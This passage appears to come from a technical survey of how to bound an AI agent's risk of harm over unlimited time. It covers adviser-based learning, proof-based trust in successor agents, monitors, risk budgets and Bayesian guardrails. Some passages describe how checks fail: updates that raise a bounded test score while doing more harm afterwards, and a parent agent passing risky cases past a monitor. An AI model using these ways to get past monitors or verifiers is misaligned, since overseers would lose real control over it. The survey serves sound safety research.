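One reply suggests a bound on how quickly the agent improves: by step T, it would be within ε of optimal with a probability that rises with T. The commenter expects such bounds to be available for environments with the Markov property, though probably not for general environments. These bounds would make the long-run promise more precise, but they wouldn't limit irreversible harm before step T.

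Another reply is that an event with a positive probability at every step doesn't have to happen eventually. As the agent gathers more real evidence, it may take more false evidence to mislead it. Suppose each bit has a one-in-ten-billion chance of flipping at any step, and misleading the agent takes one more flipped bit each time its age increases tenfold. Every tenfold increase in age then divides the chance of being misled at a given step by ten billion. These chances have a finite sum over an unlimited number of steps, so the agent may never be misled.

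That answers the argument about false evidence, but cosmic rays can also hit the part of the program that chooses actions. The number of flipped bits needed to corrupt that part doesn't grow as the agent learns. Better hardware can make this hazard extremely small, but harm is still certain over unlimited time if the hazard stays constant.

### Learning from an adviser

Kosoy replied to Cohen that delegative reinforcement learning is safe in more than an asymptotic sense. In this method, the agent can delegate any decision to an adviser, who acts in its place while the agent watches. The guarantee has these assumptions:

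- The adviser never takes an action that leads into a trap.
- In every state, the adviser has more than some minimum probability of taking an action that is optimal in the long run.
- The environment has the Markov property, with finitely many states and actions.
- The agent starts with a list of N hypotheses about the environment and the adviser, and one of them is true.

The agent gives the hypotheses equal probability at first, updates these probabilities as it observes more, and drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η. It periodically samples a hypothesis according to these probabilities and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because the adviser takes only safe actions. Otherwise, the agent asks the adviser for help.

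The agent can therefore enter a trap only if it has dropped the true hypothesis, and Ville's inequality bounds the chance of that. Let w be the probability the agent assigns to the true hypothesis. Then 1/w is a supermartingale that starts at N, the number of hypotheses, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/η is at most ηN. With 100 hypotheses and a threshold η of 0.0001, the agent has at most a 1% chance of entering a trap, however long it runs.

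Kosoy's theorem bounds regret when each step's reward counts for γ times as much as the previous step's. Such an agent effectively plans about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. With suitable settings, and measured as a share of the highest possible total reward:

regret ≤ C · (1 − γ)^(1/4)

Here C depends on the number of hypotheses and actions, on how often the adviser acts optimally, and on how bad recoverable mistakes are. The number of delegations grows roughly as (1 − γ)^(−1/4), so planning 10,000 times further ahead divides the regret bound by 10 and multiplies the number of delegations by about 10. The developer has to choose γ in advance, because η and the time between draws depend on it.

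The risk of traps stays bounded for all time because the adviser is assumed to be perfect. Kosoy describes a generalisation in which following the adviser carries a small chance of losing long-term value or of entering a corrupt state, where the adviser or the agent's inputs are compromised. If that chance stays the same at every step, it is a constant hazard, and the total risk keeps growing over time.

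Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee for environments that may have infinitely many states. It is more likely to defer to a mentor when it expects to learn more from the mentor. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring goes to zero. These results are again about the limit, and they depend on trusting the mentor to explore safely.

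Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor could always avoid one. They get a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that can be learned from examples, and that an action the mentor recommends in one state is nearly as safe in similar states. The agent asks for help whenever its current state is too different from those it has already asked about.

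Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to agents that must also earn rewards, with infinitely many possible states. Apart from a logarithmic factor, their bound on the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor, over a run of T steps, is proportional to:

T^(−1/(2n + 2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The bound is lower for longer planned runs because the agent then applies a stricter test of similarity from the start. The risk doesn't fall as a given run goes on. Progress is also very slow in high dimensions. With n = 10, dividing the bound by ten requires a run 10²² times as long.

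An agent with no planned end can use this method in successive runs, each twice as long as the last. The bounds on the extra risk from each run shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, so the agent's total extra risk is bounded for all time. But that total excludes the mentor's own risk, which may have no such bound.

### Trusting a successor

An agent that can rewrite its own code could also change the part that checks its actions. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with an untrusted suggester and a trusted verifier. The suggester proposes an action and a formal proof that the action is at least as good as a default, such as doing nothing. The verifier checks the proof, and the agent takes the default if the proof is invalid. Like the Airlock described earlier, this design gives a guarantee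 for any suggester, as long as everything the proof system proves is true.

In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Nada Amin similarly proposes requiring self-modifying programs to supply a proof with each modification. This would make it possible to prove properties of the whole system even as its code changes.

The difficulty comes when the agent proposes to create a successor with the same design. The agent can't check all of the successor's actions in advance. MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains that an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The agent therefore needs a general argument that the successor acts only on proofs and that whatever the successor proves is true.

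Löb's theorem (1955) blocks the second part of this argument. Under the theorem, a proof system of the relevant kind can prove "if this statement is provable in this system, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. An agent therefore can't use this argument to approve a successor with the same proof system, even when the change is obviously safe. Fallenstein and Soares, following earlier work by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, call this the Löbian obstacle and show that it also affects Gödel machines, an older design for self-improving programs that rely on proofs.

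Adding the missing principle as an axiom would make the system inconsistent. Applied to the statement 0 = 1, the principle implies that the system can't prove a contradiction, so the system would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system of this kind can do that only if it is inconsistent. An inconsistent system can prove anything, so the verifier could approve any action.

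### Putting a task off forever

Too much trust in a successor causes a different problem, which Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent's only goal is that someone presses a button, and it doesn't matter when. At each step the agent can press the button or leave itself unchanged. It reasons as follows:

1. If I don't press the button now, I will face the same choice at the next step.
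2. I will then either press it or have a proof that it will be pressed later.
3. Whatever I prove is true, so the button will be pressed either way.
4. I therefore don't need to press it now.

The same reasoning applies at every step, so the agent never presses the button.

The paradox depends on the unlimited horizon. If there were a last step, the agent would have no successor to rely on then and would have to press the button. Without a last step, each version relies on the next, and no version ever has to act. An observer could never identify a step at which the agent had failed, because it might still press the button later.

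The paradox also arises for agents that don't use formal proofs. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* restates it with reflective oracles, which are idealised devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the device.

The last step of the reasoning fails if the reward for pressing the button shrinks over time, because pressing it now is then worth more than pressing it later. Without discounting, a press after a billion steps is worth as much as a press now.

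### How many successors can a repair allow?

The Löbian obstacle prevents procrastination, since an agent that can't trust its successor has to press the button itself. Removing the obstacle therefore risks bringing back the procrastination paradox.

The simplest repair gives each successor a slightly weaker proof system. Let T₀ be the standard axioms of set theory, and let each system Tₙ₊₁ add to Tₙ the principle that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. The chain ends at T₀, so the procrastination paradox can't arise, according to a comment on *relating modal polymorphism to pa with soundness*. But once the agent reaches T₀, it can't justify any more rewrites this way. If it rewrites itself once a week, it gets there in seven weeks from T₇ and in about 19 years from T₁₀₀₀.

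Other repairs allow an endless sequence of successors. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two constructions in which each agent can justify activating the next and no agent's deductive power falls below a fixed level. *Vingean Reflection* reports that one repair, Marcello's Waterfall, leads to procrastination, while parametric polymorphism and a modified Waterfall avoid it.

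Fallenstein and Soares describe an endless sequence of sound proof systems in which each system can prove that the next is correct about a limited class of statements. A statement in this class has the form "some condition holds at every step", where a computer could check the condition for any particular step. "The agent has done no harm by step t, for every t" has this form if a computer can simulate the environment. "The agent eventually presses the button" does not, because it requires only that the agent press the button at some step. Avoiding harm is therefore a better candidate than eventually finishing a task for a guarantee that carries through the whole sequence. Fallenstein and Soares show that comparisons of total discounted reward can also have this form.

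Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, avoid Löb's theorem by using probabilities instead of proofs. They prove, under strong assumptions, that an agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself. One assumption is that the agent can estimate the value of its best future action without knowing which action that is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. Another assumption is that a modification can change the agent's response to only one observation.

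Realistic versions of the theorem will probably still need to limit self-modification. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change was good, because it can't see all the consequences in a finite time. Under the theorem, the agent also keeps whatever values it already has, so the result helps with safety only if the original agent was safe.

### Checking each update with a program

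Developers may prefer to check updates with tests or an automated reviewer instead of formal proofs. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no program that always gives a verdict can approve exactly the updates that are real improvements. If such a checker existed, someone could write an update that runs the checker on itself, then behaves badly if approved and well if rejected, so either verdict would be wrong. The result also applies to checkers that use randomness, even if they are allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time.

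The theorem allows a checker that never approves a bad update but sometimes rejects a good one. Shields and proof checkers work this way. A developer can also restrict the check to a finite list of updates and a bounded test. If the list contains an update that does better on that test, the program can find one, but that update may not do better elsewhere.

Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which each one raises the agent's test score but lowers its true quality. For instance, if the test lasts 1,000 steps, each new version might do slightly less harm during the test and more harm afterwards. Verifiers can also become unreliable as the agent changes. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* cites a robotics system, SEAR, in which 91% of the later runs that one saved verifier passed should not have passed.

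A checker with a constant chance of approving a harmful update will eventually approve one if such updates keep coming. Over an endless sequence of updates, the chances of error must therefore add up to a finite total. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) warns that a checker strict enough to achieve this may also stop the system from improving.

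## Can a guarantee be renewed while the agent runs?

A permanent guarantee has to cover every later change to an agent and its surroundings. An operator could instead stop the agent when its guarantee expires, or issue a new guarantee each month. Each new guarantee can take into account what people have learned since the last one, but the risks from all the months still add up.

### Ending the run

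*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI systems that provably halt after finitely many steps. The paper starts from Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can determine, for every possible AI system, whether its outputs always pass a given test. If a system always halts and its inputs have a fixed length of L bits, the problem is solvable, because someone could run the system on all 2ᴸ inputs and test each output.

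For an input of 1,000 bits, that would take about 10³⁰¹ runs. A more practical method is a filter that tests each output as it is produced and replaces any that fails with a harmless default. The filter also requires the system to halt, because it can't test an output the system never produces.

A language model halts on each request because software cuts it off after a set number of tokens. An agent calls the model in a loop, and Melo and colleagues point out that the loop may never end even though each call does. They suggest a step counter for the whole system, or a built-in parameter that makes the model's output trivial after a set number of rounds. No input must be able to move the system out of its final state, which makes that state an absorbing set. They would also allow a small group of final states, perhaps 32, few enough for specialists to examine each one.

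If a counter stops the agent by step T, its risk of doing harm within T steps equals its risk of ever doing harm, and dynamic programming can compute that risk when the model is small enough. Melo and colleagues stress that halting doesn't make the agent safe. For example, the program described earlier that counts down and then deletes everything also halts.

Another option is to subtract a penalty for running from the agent's reward until continuing is never worthwhile. This is weaker than a counter because it works only if the agent actually pursues that reward.

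All of this depends on the agent not being restarted after it stops. Suppose a scheduler restarts the stopping version of the file agent every morning with the previous day's notes. Each run has a 1 in 41 chance of harm, so the agent is more likely than not to have done harm by the end of its 29th run. The one-in-a-million restarts described earlier have the same effect, but more slowly.

Keeping the notes can make things worse, because a run that inherits a malicious instruction from them doesn't begin in the certified starting state. Wiping the memory restores that state, but each new run still adds its own risk, and the agent loses what it learned about its user.

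### A risk budget for endless periods

Suppose an operator certifies the agent for one period at a time and wants the total risk to stay below d. Equal allowances would use up any budget eventually, so the allowances, like the hazards earlier, must have a finite sum. One suitable schedule gives period k an allowance of

d / (k(k + 1)) = d/k − d/(k + 1)

When the operator adds up the allowances, each period's second term cancels the next period's first term. The first K periods therefore use d − d/(K + 1), and the total over all periods is d. The periods don't have to be independent, because the chance of harm in at least one period is at most the sum of the chances for the individual periods.

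The table uses d = 5% and treats each run of the stopping file agent as one period. The third column gives the highest chance of harm per step in Elevated that meets the allowance, if the agent otherwise returns to Normal. The last column gives the number of independent, harmless periods needed to show with 95% confidence that the risk is within the allowance.

| Period | Allowance | Highest chance of harm per step in Elevated | Harmless test periods needed |
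|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 1.03% | 119 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 0.34% | 358 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 0.018% | 6,590 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 0.0002% | 605,000 |

The file agent's actual chance of harm per step in Elevated is 1%, so it qualifies only for the first period. To qualify for period 100, it would have to be about 5,000 times safer. By then it would have completed only 99 periods, so the operator would need about 6,100 identical agents running in parallel to collect enough evidence, and that number keeps growing in later periods.

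If every period has a new test, the tests' chances of error also add up, so the operator needs a second shrinking budget to limit their total. If that budget follows the same schedule as the first, the number of harmless test periods needed for period 100 rises to about 2.5 million.

Estimating probabilities from logs is even more demanding. The error in Baheri and Wei's bound shrinks with the square root of the number of logged runs, so making it 5,050 times smaller takes about 25 million times as many runs. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* gives a similar rule for a program trained to approve or reject an agent's updates. If the program's allowance for errors falls as 1/n², it needs labelled examples in proportion to n⁴. In a simulation with five new examples per update, the program had too few examples at each of 200 updates.

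Such a program also has to reject most safe updates. Suppose it judges each update by a measurement that is normally distributed for both safe and unsafe updates, with averages one standard deviation apart. By the paper's formula, the best possible program then approves 17% of safe updates at an allowance of 2.5%, and 0.03% at the allowance for period 100. Over an endless run on this schedule, it would approve fewer than one safe update on average, even if every proposed update were safe. If the number of updates is known in advance, equal allowances approve the most safe updates. But with 5% divided equally among 100 updates, the best program approves only about 1% of the safe ones.

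The paper's alternative is to approve updates by proof, which uses none of the budget. If the current version is safe by some margin, and there is a proven limit on how much any change to its parameters can affect its behaviour, then all sufficiently small changes are safe. The agent can make any number of updates within that range but can't leave it without a new proof. For a model the size of Qwen-7B, about two training steps fit within the proven range.

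### Charging for risk when an agent gains authority

A fixed schedule wastes part of the budget if the agent's actual risk is lower than its allowance. Suppose an agent has a certified risk of 0.1% in every period. Under the schedule above, it could run for only six periods, because the seventh period's allowance is below 0.1%. If the operator deducted only the certified risk each period, the same 5% budget would last 50 periods.

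*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) develops this kind of accounting for agents that create other agents. A coding agent might start several helpers to diagnose a fault, which might start their own. Most of them work in a sandbox, where outside controls prevent the specified harm. Under the proposal, called progressive risk vesting, creating a helper deducts nothing from a shared budget. A program called the governor makes a deduction only when it lets a helper do something that could cause the harm, such as deploying code.

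For each approved request i, the governor needs a certificate that the chance of harm is at most aᵢ, given everything that has happened so far. It rejects any request that would take the total above δ. The chance that any approved request causes harm is then at most δ:

1. Given the history, request i causes harm with probability at most aᵢ.
2. Averaging over all possible histories, the chance that it causes harm is at most the average value of aᵢ.
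3. Adding these chances over all requests gives at most the average total deduction, which never exceeds δ.

The theorem allows helpers to fail together and the tree of agents to grow without limit, but it takes valid certificates as inputs and doesn't explain how to obtain them. Wang notes that a learned monitor's risk score isn't enough. Suppose half of all requests are harmless and the other half cause harm with probability 2%. A monitor that gives every request a risk of 1% is right on average. But if the parent agent tends to pass on the difficult cases, and these are the dangerous ones, the approved requests have a 2% risk and the governor counts only half of it.

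The numerical results come from synthetic models, not deployed agents. In one simulation with a total budget of 5% and a charge of 1%, charging for every candidate helper limited each task to five. Charging only for the chosen helper made it worthwhile to create 14, which raised the average net value of the result by 5.75%.

A second model shows why the number of agents with authority matters. Each of these agents causes harm with probability 0.5% and passes authority to a random number of helpers, with no budget limiting the total.

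| Average number of helpers given authority | Chance of any harm in the whole tree |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9.7% |
| 1.4 | 51.9% |

If each agent gives authority to an average of 0.6 new agents, the tree contains 2.5 agents with authority on average, so the total risk is close to 2.5 × 0.5%, or 1.25%. If the average is 1.4, there is a 51.1% chance that the tree never stops growing, in which case harm is certain to occur eventually. Cutting the risk per agent from 0.5% to 0.001% would then lower the total risk only to 51.1%.

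Enforcing the budget would prevent this, but the budget never refills. If each risky action carries a 1% risk, a persistent agent with a 5% budget can take only five such actions in its lifetime. After that, it can work only in the sandbox unless the operator finds actions with a certified risk of zero or accepts more total risk.

### Monitoring that stays valid at every moment

An operator who can't certify an agent in advance might monitor it and stop it when the evidence suggests it is unsafe. Ordinary statistical tests don't suit this because their error rates hold only if the time of the test is fixed beforehand. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated after every task, will eventually raise a false alarm about an acceptable agent.

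*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods without this problem. These methods treat a test as a bet against the claim being tested. The bettor starts with one unit of money, and the stakes are set so that the bettor can't expect a profit if the claim is true. The bettor's wealth, called an e-process, measures the evidence against the claim and remains valid whenever someone chooses to look at it or stop the test.

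Suppose the claim is that the agent has an incident, such as a blocked attempt to delete a shared file, on at most 1% of tasks. One possible bet multiplies the wealth by 5 after a task with an incident and by 0.9596 after a task without one. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.9596 = 1, and if the rate is lower, the average is below 1. By Ville's inequality, if the claim is true, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The operator can therefore check after every task for as long as the agent runs, and raise the alarm if the wealth reaches 20.

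If the true rate is 5%, the alarm comes after 73 to 112 tasks on average, and by then the agent has had around four or five incidents. The method is therefore suited to warning signs and near misses, because the alarm comes too late if the incidents are themselves the harm.

A long safe record can also delay the alarm. After 500 tasks without an incident, the bettor's wealth is about one billionth of a unit. If the agent's incident rate then jumps to 5%, the wealth takes about 570 to 610 tasks on average to reach 20.

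The bettor can avoid much of this delay by holding money back. Suppose a new bet starts every 100 tasks, and the k-th bet receives 1/(k(k + 1)) of the original unit. These shares add up to 1, so the limit on false alarms still holds. The sixth bet starts with 1/42 of a unit, just as the agent deteriorates, and reaches 20 after about 160 to 200 tasks on average.

*E-valuator* (2025) adapts this method to language-model agents. A verifier scores the agent's partial run after each step. The evidence that the run will fail is the probability of the scores so far among failed runs, divided by their probability among successful runs. The operator raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 1/α, so at most a fraction α of successful runs trigger one.

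That limit applies to false alarms, not missed failures, so a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) points out that the two probabilities have to be estimated from past runs, so the limit holds only with high probability over the choice of those runs. The method was designed to tell correct results from incorrect ones, and *E-valuator* lists early detection of harmful runs as a future use. The method also learns from completed, labeled runs, and an agent that never stops doesn't produce any.

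### What a clean record proves

Betting can also put an upper limit on the incident rate. To test the claim that the rate has been at least q on every task, the bettor places bets that multiply their wealth by 1/(1 − q) after each clean task and lose everything at the first incident. After n clean tasks, the wealth has reached 20 for every q above about 3/n. The operator can rule out those rates, which leaves an upper limit of about 3/n, and can update the limit after every task. Ramdas and colleagues use the term "confidence sequence" for a series of limits or intervals that are simultaneously valid at all times.

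After 1,000 tasks without a failure, the operator can rule out with 95% confidence that the failure rate was 0.3% or more per task throughout. If the rate is constant, the risk of at least one failure in the next 17 tasks is then below 5%. In general, a clean record supports a 5% risk limit for a future period about 1/58 as long.

This method doesn't lead to a lifetime guarantee even if the agent's record stays clean forever, because the limit after t tasks is about 3/t, and the sum of these limits over all future tasks is infinite.

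Prior evidence that the system has no dangerous defects can extend the horizon. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) assumes that a system has a constant chance of a mishap per task and that an assessor has some confidence, such as 90%, that this chance is exactly zero. It assumes nothing else about the chance and uses the worst case. With 90% confidence and a clean record, the probability of no mishap over a period five times as long as the record is at least 94%. The worst case is a defect with about a 30% chance of causing a mishap during the original record and an 84% chance during the longer period.

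| Future period as a multiple of the clean record | Prior probability of no defect needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 100 | 95% |

The record contributes less as the future period gets longer. For an unlimited period, it contributes nothing in the worst case, because a defect could be rare enough to have gone unnoticed so far and still cause a mishap eventually.

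If the assessor is right to be 92% confident that the system has no defect, the chance of it ever having a mishap is at most 8%. Renewing the guarantee doesn't raise that limit, because the uncertainty is about a single fact, whether the defect exists. But the assessor needs a good reason for the 92%. Bishop and colleagues don't expect substantial confidence in a zero mishap rate for self-driving cars sold to the public, and the same surely goes for a language-model agent with access to email. Such confidence might be reasonable for a small, carefully verified shield.

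Aviation offers a precedent for this kind of renewal. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that the Airbus A320 series had made more than 62 million flights, while test flights before certification might number only about a thousand. Those tests can support a prediction for the first six months of a small fleet, but not for the aircraft's entire lifetime. A clean record over those six months then supports a prediction for the next six months of a larger fleet.

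The guarantee covers less calendar time if the fleet is growing. Suppose the record supports a future period with five times as much operation as the past. With a constant fleet, one clean year supports five more. If the fleet starts from nothing and adds units at a steady rate, total operation grows with the square of time. It reaches six times its first-year amount √6 = 2.45 years after the start, so one clean year supports only 1.45 more. The guarantee would run out much sooner for an AI agent that gains millions of users in weeks.

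All of these predictions assume that future tasks resemble past ones. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) examines how much of a self-driving car's record remains useful when the car moves to a new environment. Reusing the record requires an assumption about how the risks in the two environments are related. In an example with 200 clean scenarios in the new environment, adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old one raises confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%. More scenarios from the old environment would add very little. A persistent agent can face the same problem whenever its model, tools or user's habits change, and its operator may not notice the change.

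### A harm bound that doesn't require knowing the true model

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking each action against many possible models of the world, called theories. Each theory gives probabilities for future observations and for harm. A program called a guardrail starts with a probability for each theory and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. It blocks an action if the action's chance of harm is too high under any sufficiently plausible theory.

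The guarantee depends on the true theory remaining plausible. Let w be its current probability. Suppose the next observation is z, to which the true theory gives probability P*(z). Let P(z) be the average of all the theories' probabilities for z, weighted by how likely each theory currently is. Bayes' rule multiplies w by P*(z)/P(z), so it multiplies 1/w by P(z)/P*(z). Since z really occurs with probability P*(z), the average multiplier of 1/w is

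Σ P*(z) · P(z)/P*(z) = Σ P(z) ≤ 1

where the sums run over the observations that the true theory allows. So 1/w is a supermartingale, a fact that Kosoy's guarantee also uses. By Ville's inequality, the chance that w ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ.

The guardrail can therefore keep every theory whose probability is at least α, where α is slightly less than δ times the true theory's starting probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, it keeps the true theory at every step. When it does, the highest chance of harm that any kept theory assigns to an action is at least the true chance, for all actions at all times. With 100 equally likely theories and δ = 5%, any theory whose probability is at least 0.05% can block an action. Bengio and colleagues use a slightly more elaborate rule, which compares each theory with the more likely ones but gives the same guarantee.

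The proof doesn't need the Markov property, because a theory can use the whole history. It also allows observations that depend on the agent's earlier actions, which is essential for an agent that learns as it works.

Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails on a game with ten actions and at most 25 steps, in which an unusually high reward causes an explosion that ends the game. The agent starts with 1,024 hypotheses about how rewards depend on the actions' features, all considered equally likely. With a small α, the guardrail prevented most explosions but blocked almost every action, so the agent earned little reward. The guardrail seldom blocked anything when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent.

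### From one step to a lifetime

The bound holds at all times, but it limits only the chance of harm from each action. A 10% risk per action can add up to a risk of about 93% over 25 steps. In the game, even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit per action was 10%.

A limit that shrinks with each step would turn this into a lifetime bound. At step t, the guardrail would block any action whose chance of harm exceeds d/(t(t + 1)) under at least one plausible theory. The true theory drops out of the plausible set with probability at most δ. While it is in the set, the risks of all permitted actions add up to at most d. The chance of ever doing harm is therefore at most δ + d, or 10% if both are 5%. Such bounds could also supply the certificates that Wang's governor requires, as long as the governor's total includes δ.

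But the limit soon becomes very strict. With d = 5%, from step 224 onwards the guardrail blocks any action with a one-in-a-million risk. An agent that acts once a minute reaches that step in under four hours. From then on, it can take only actions that are almost perfectly safe under every plausible theory, and there may be none.

### Is the true theory on the list?

The true theory must have a starting probability above zero. Bengio and colleagues use an example like this one to show what can otherwise go wrong. A coin is fair, but the observer gives probability to only two theories, that it lands heads 60% of the time or that it lands heads 40% of the time. The evidence for one over the other follows a random walk, so the observer becomes nearly certain of one, then the other, and never settles.

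*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a note on the paper, objects that nobody can check this condition independently. For an agent that works in the open world, confirming that the list contains the true theory means confirming that the agent's world model is adequate, which is the safety problem the bound was supposed to solve. The note accepts that the theorem is correct and the paper states the condition openly.

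The closest the paper comes to a reply is one of its open problems. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, much as people imagine how a risky decision might go wrong without modelling the whole world. Such bounds would remove the need for one theory that gets everything right, but the paper doesn't provide any.

The objection is strong for open-ended agents, though the condition requires only that the correct world model be on the list, not that anyone know which entry it is. In a small sandbox, engineers might be able to list every way the software could behave. Even there, exact probabilities are a problem, because the theorem allows only a countable list. If the file agent's list included harm probabilities of 0.010 and 0.011 but nothing in between, a true value of 0.0104 would void the guarantee.

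For a persistent agent, each theory also has to describe the entire future. A tool update like the one that made postmark-mcp copy emails to an attacker would void the bound unless some theory on the list had allowed for it. The modeller can add theories in which tools change at unknown times, but a longer list usually gives the true theory a lower starting probability. The guardrail then has to take less plausible theories into account. With a million equally likely theories instead of 100, a theory with a probability of 5 in 100 million can block an action.
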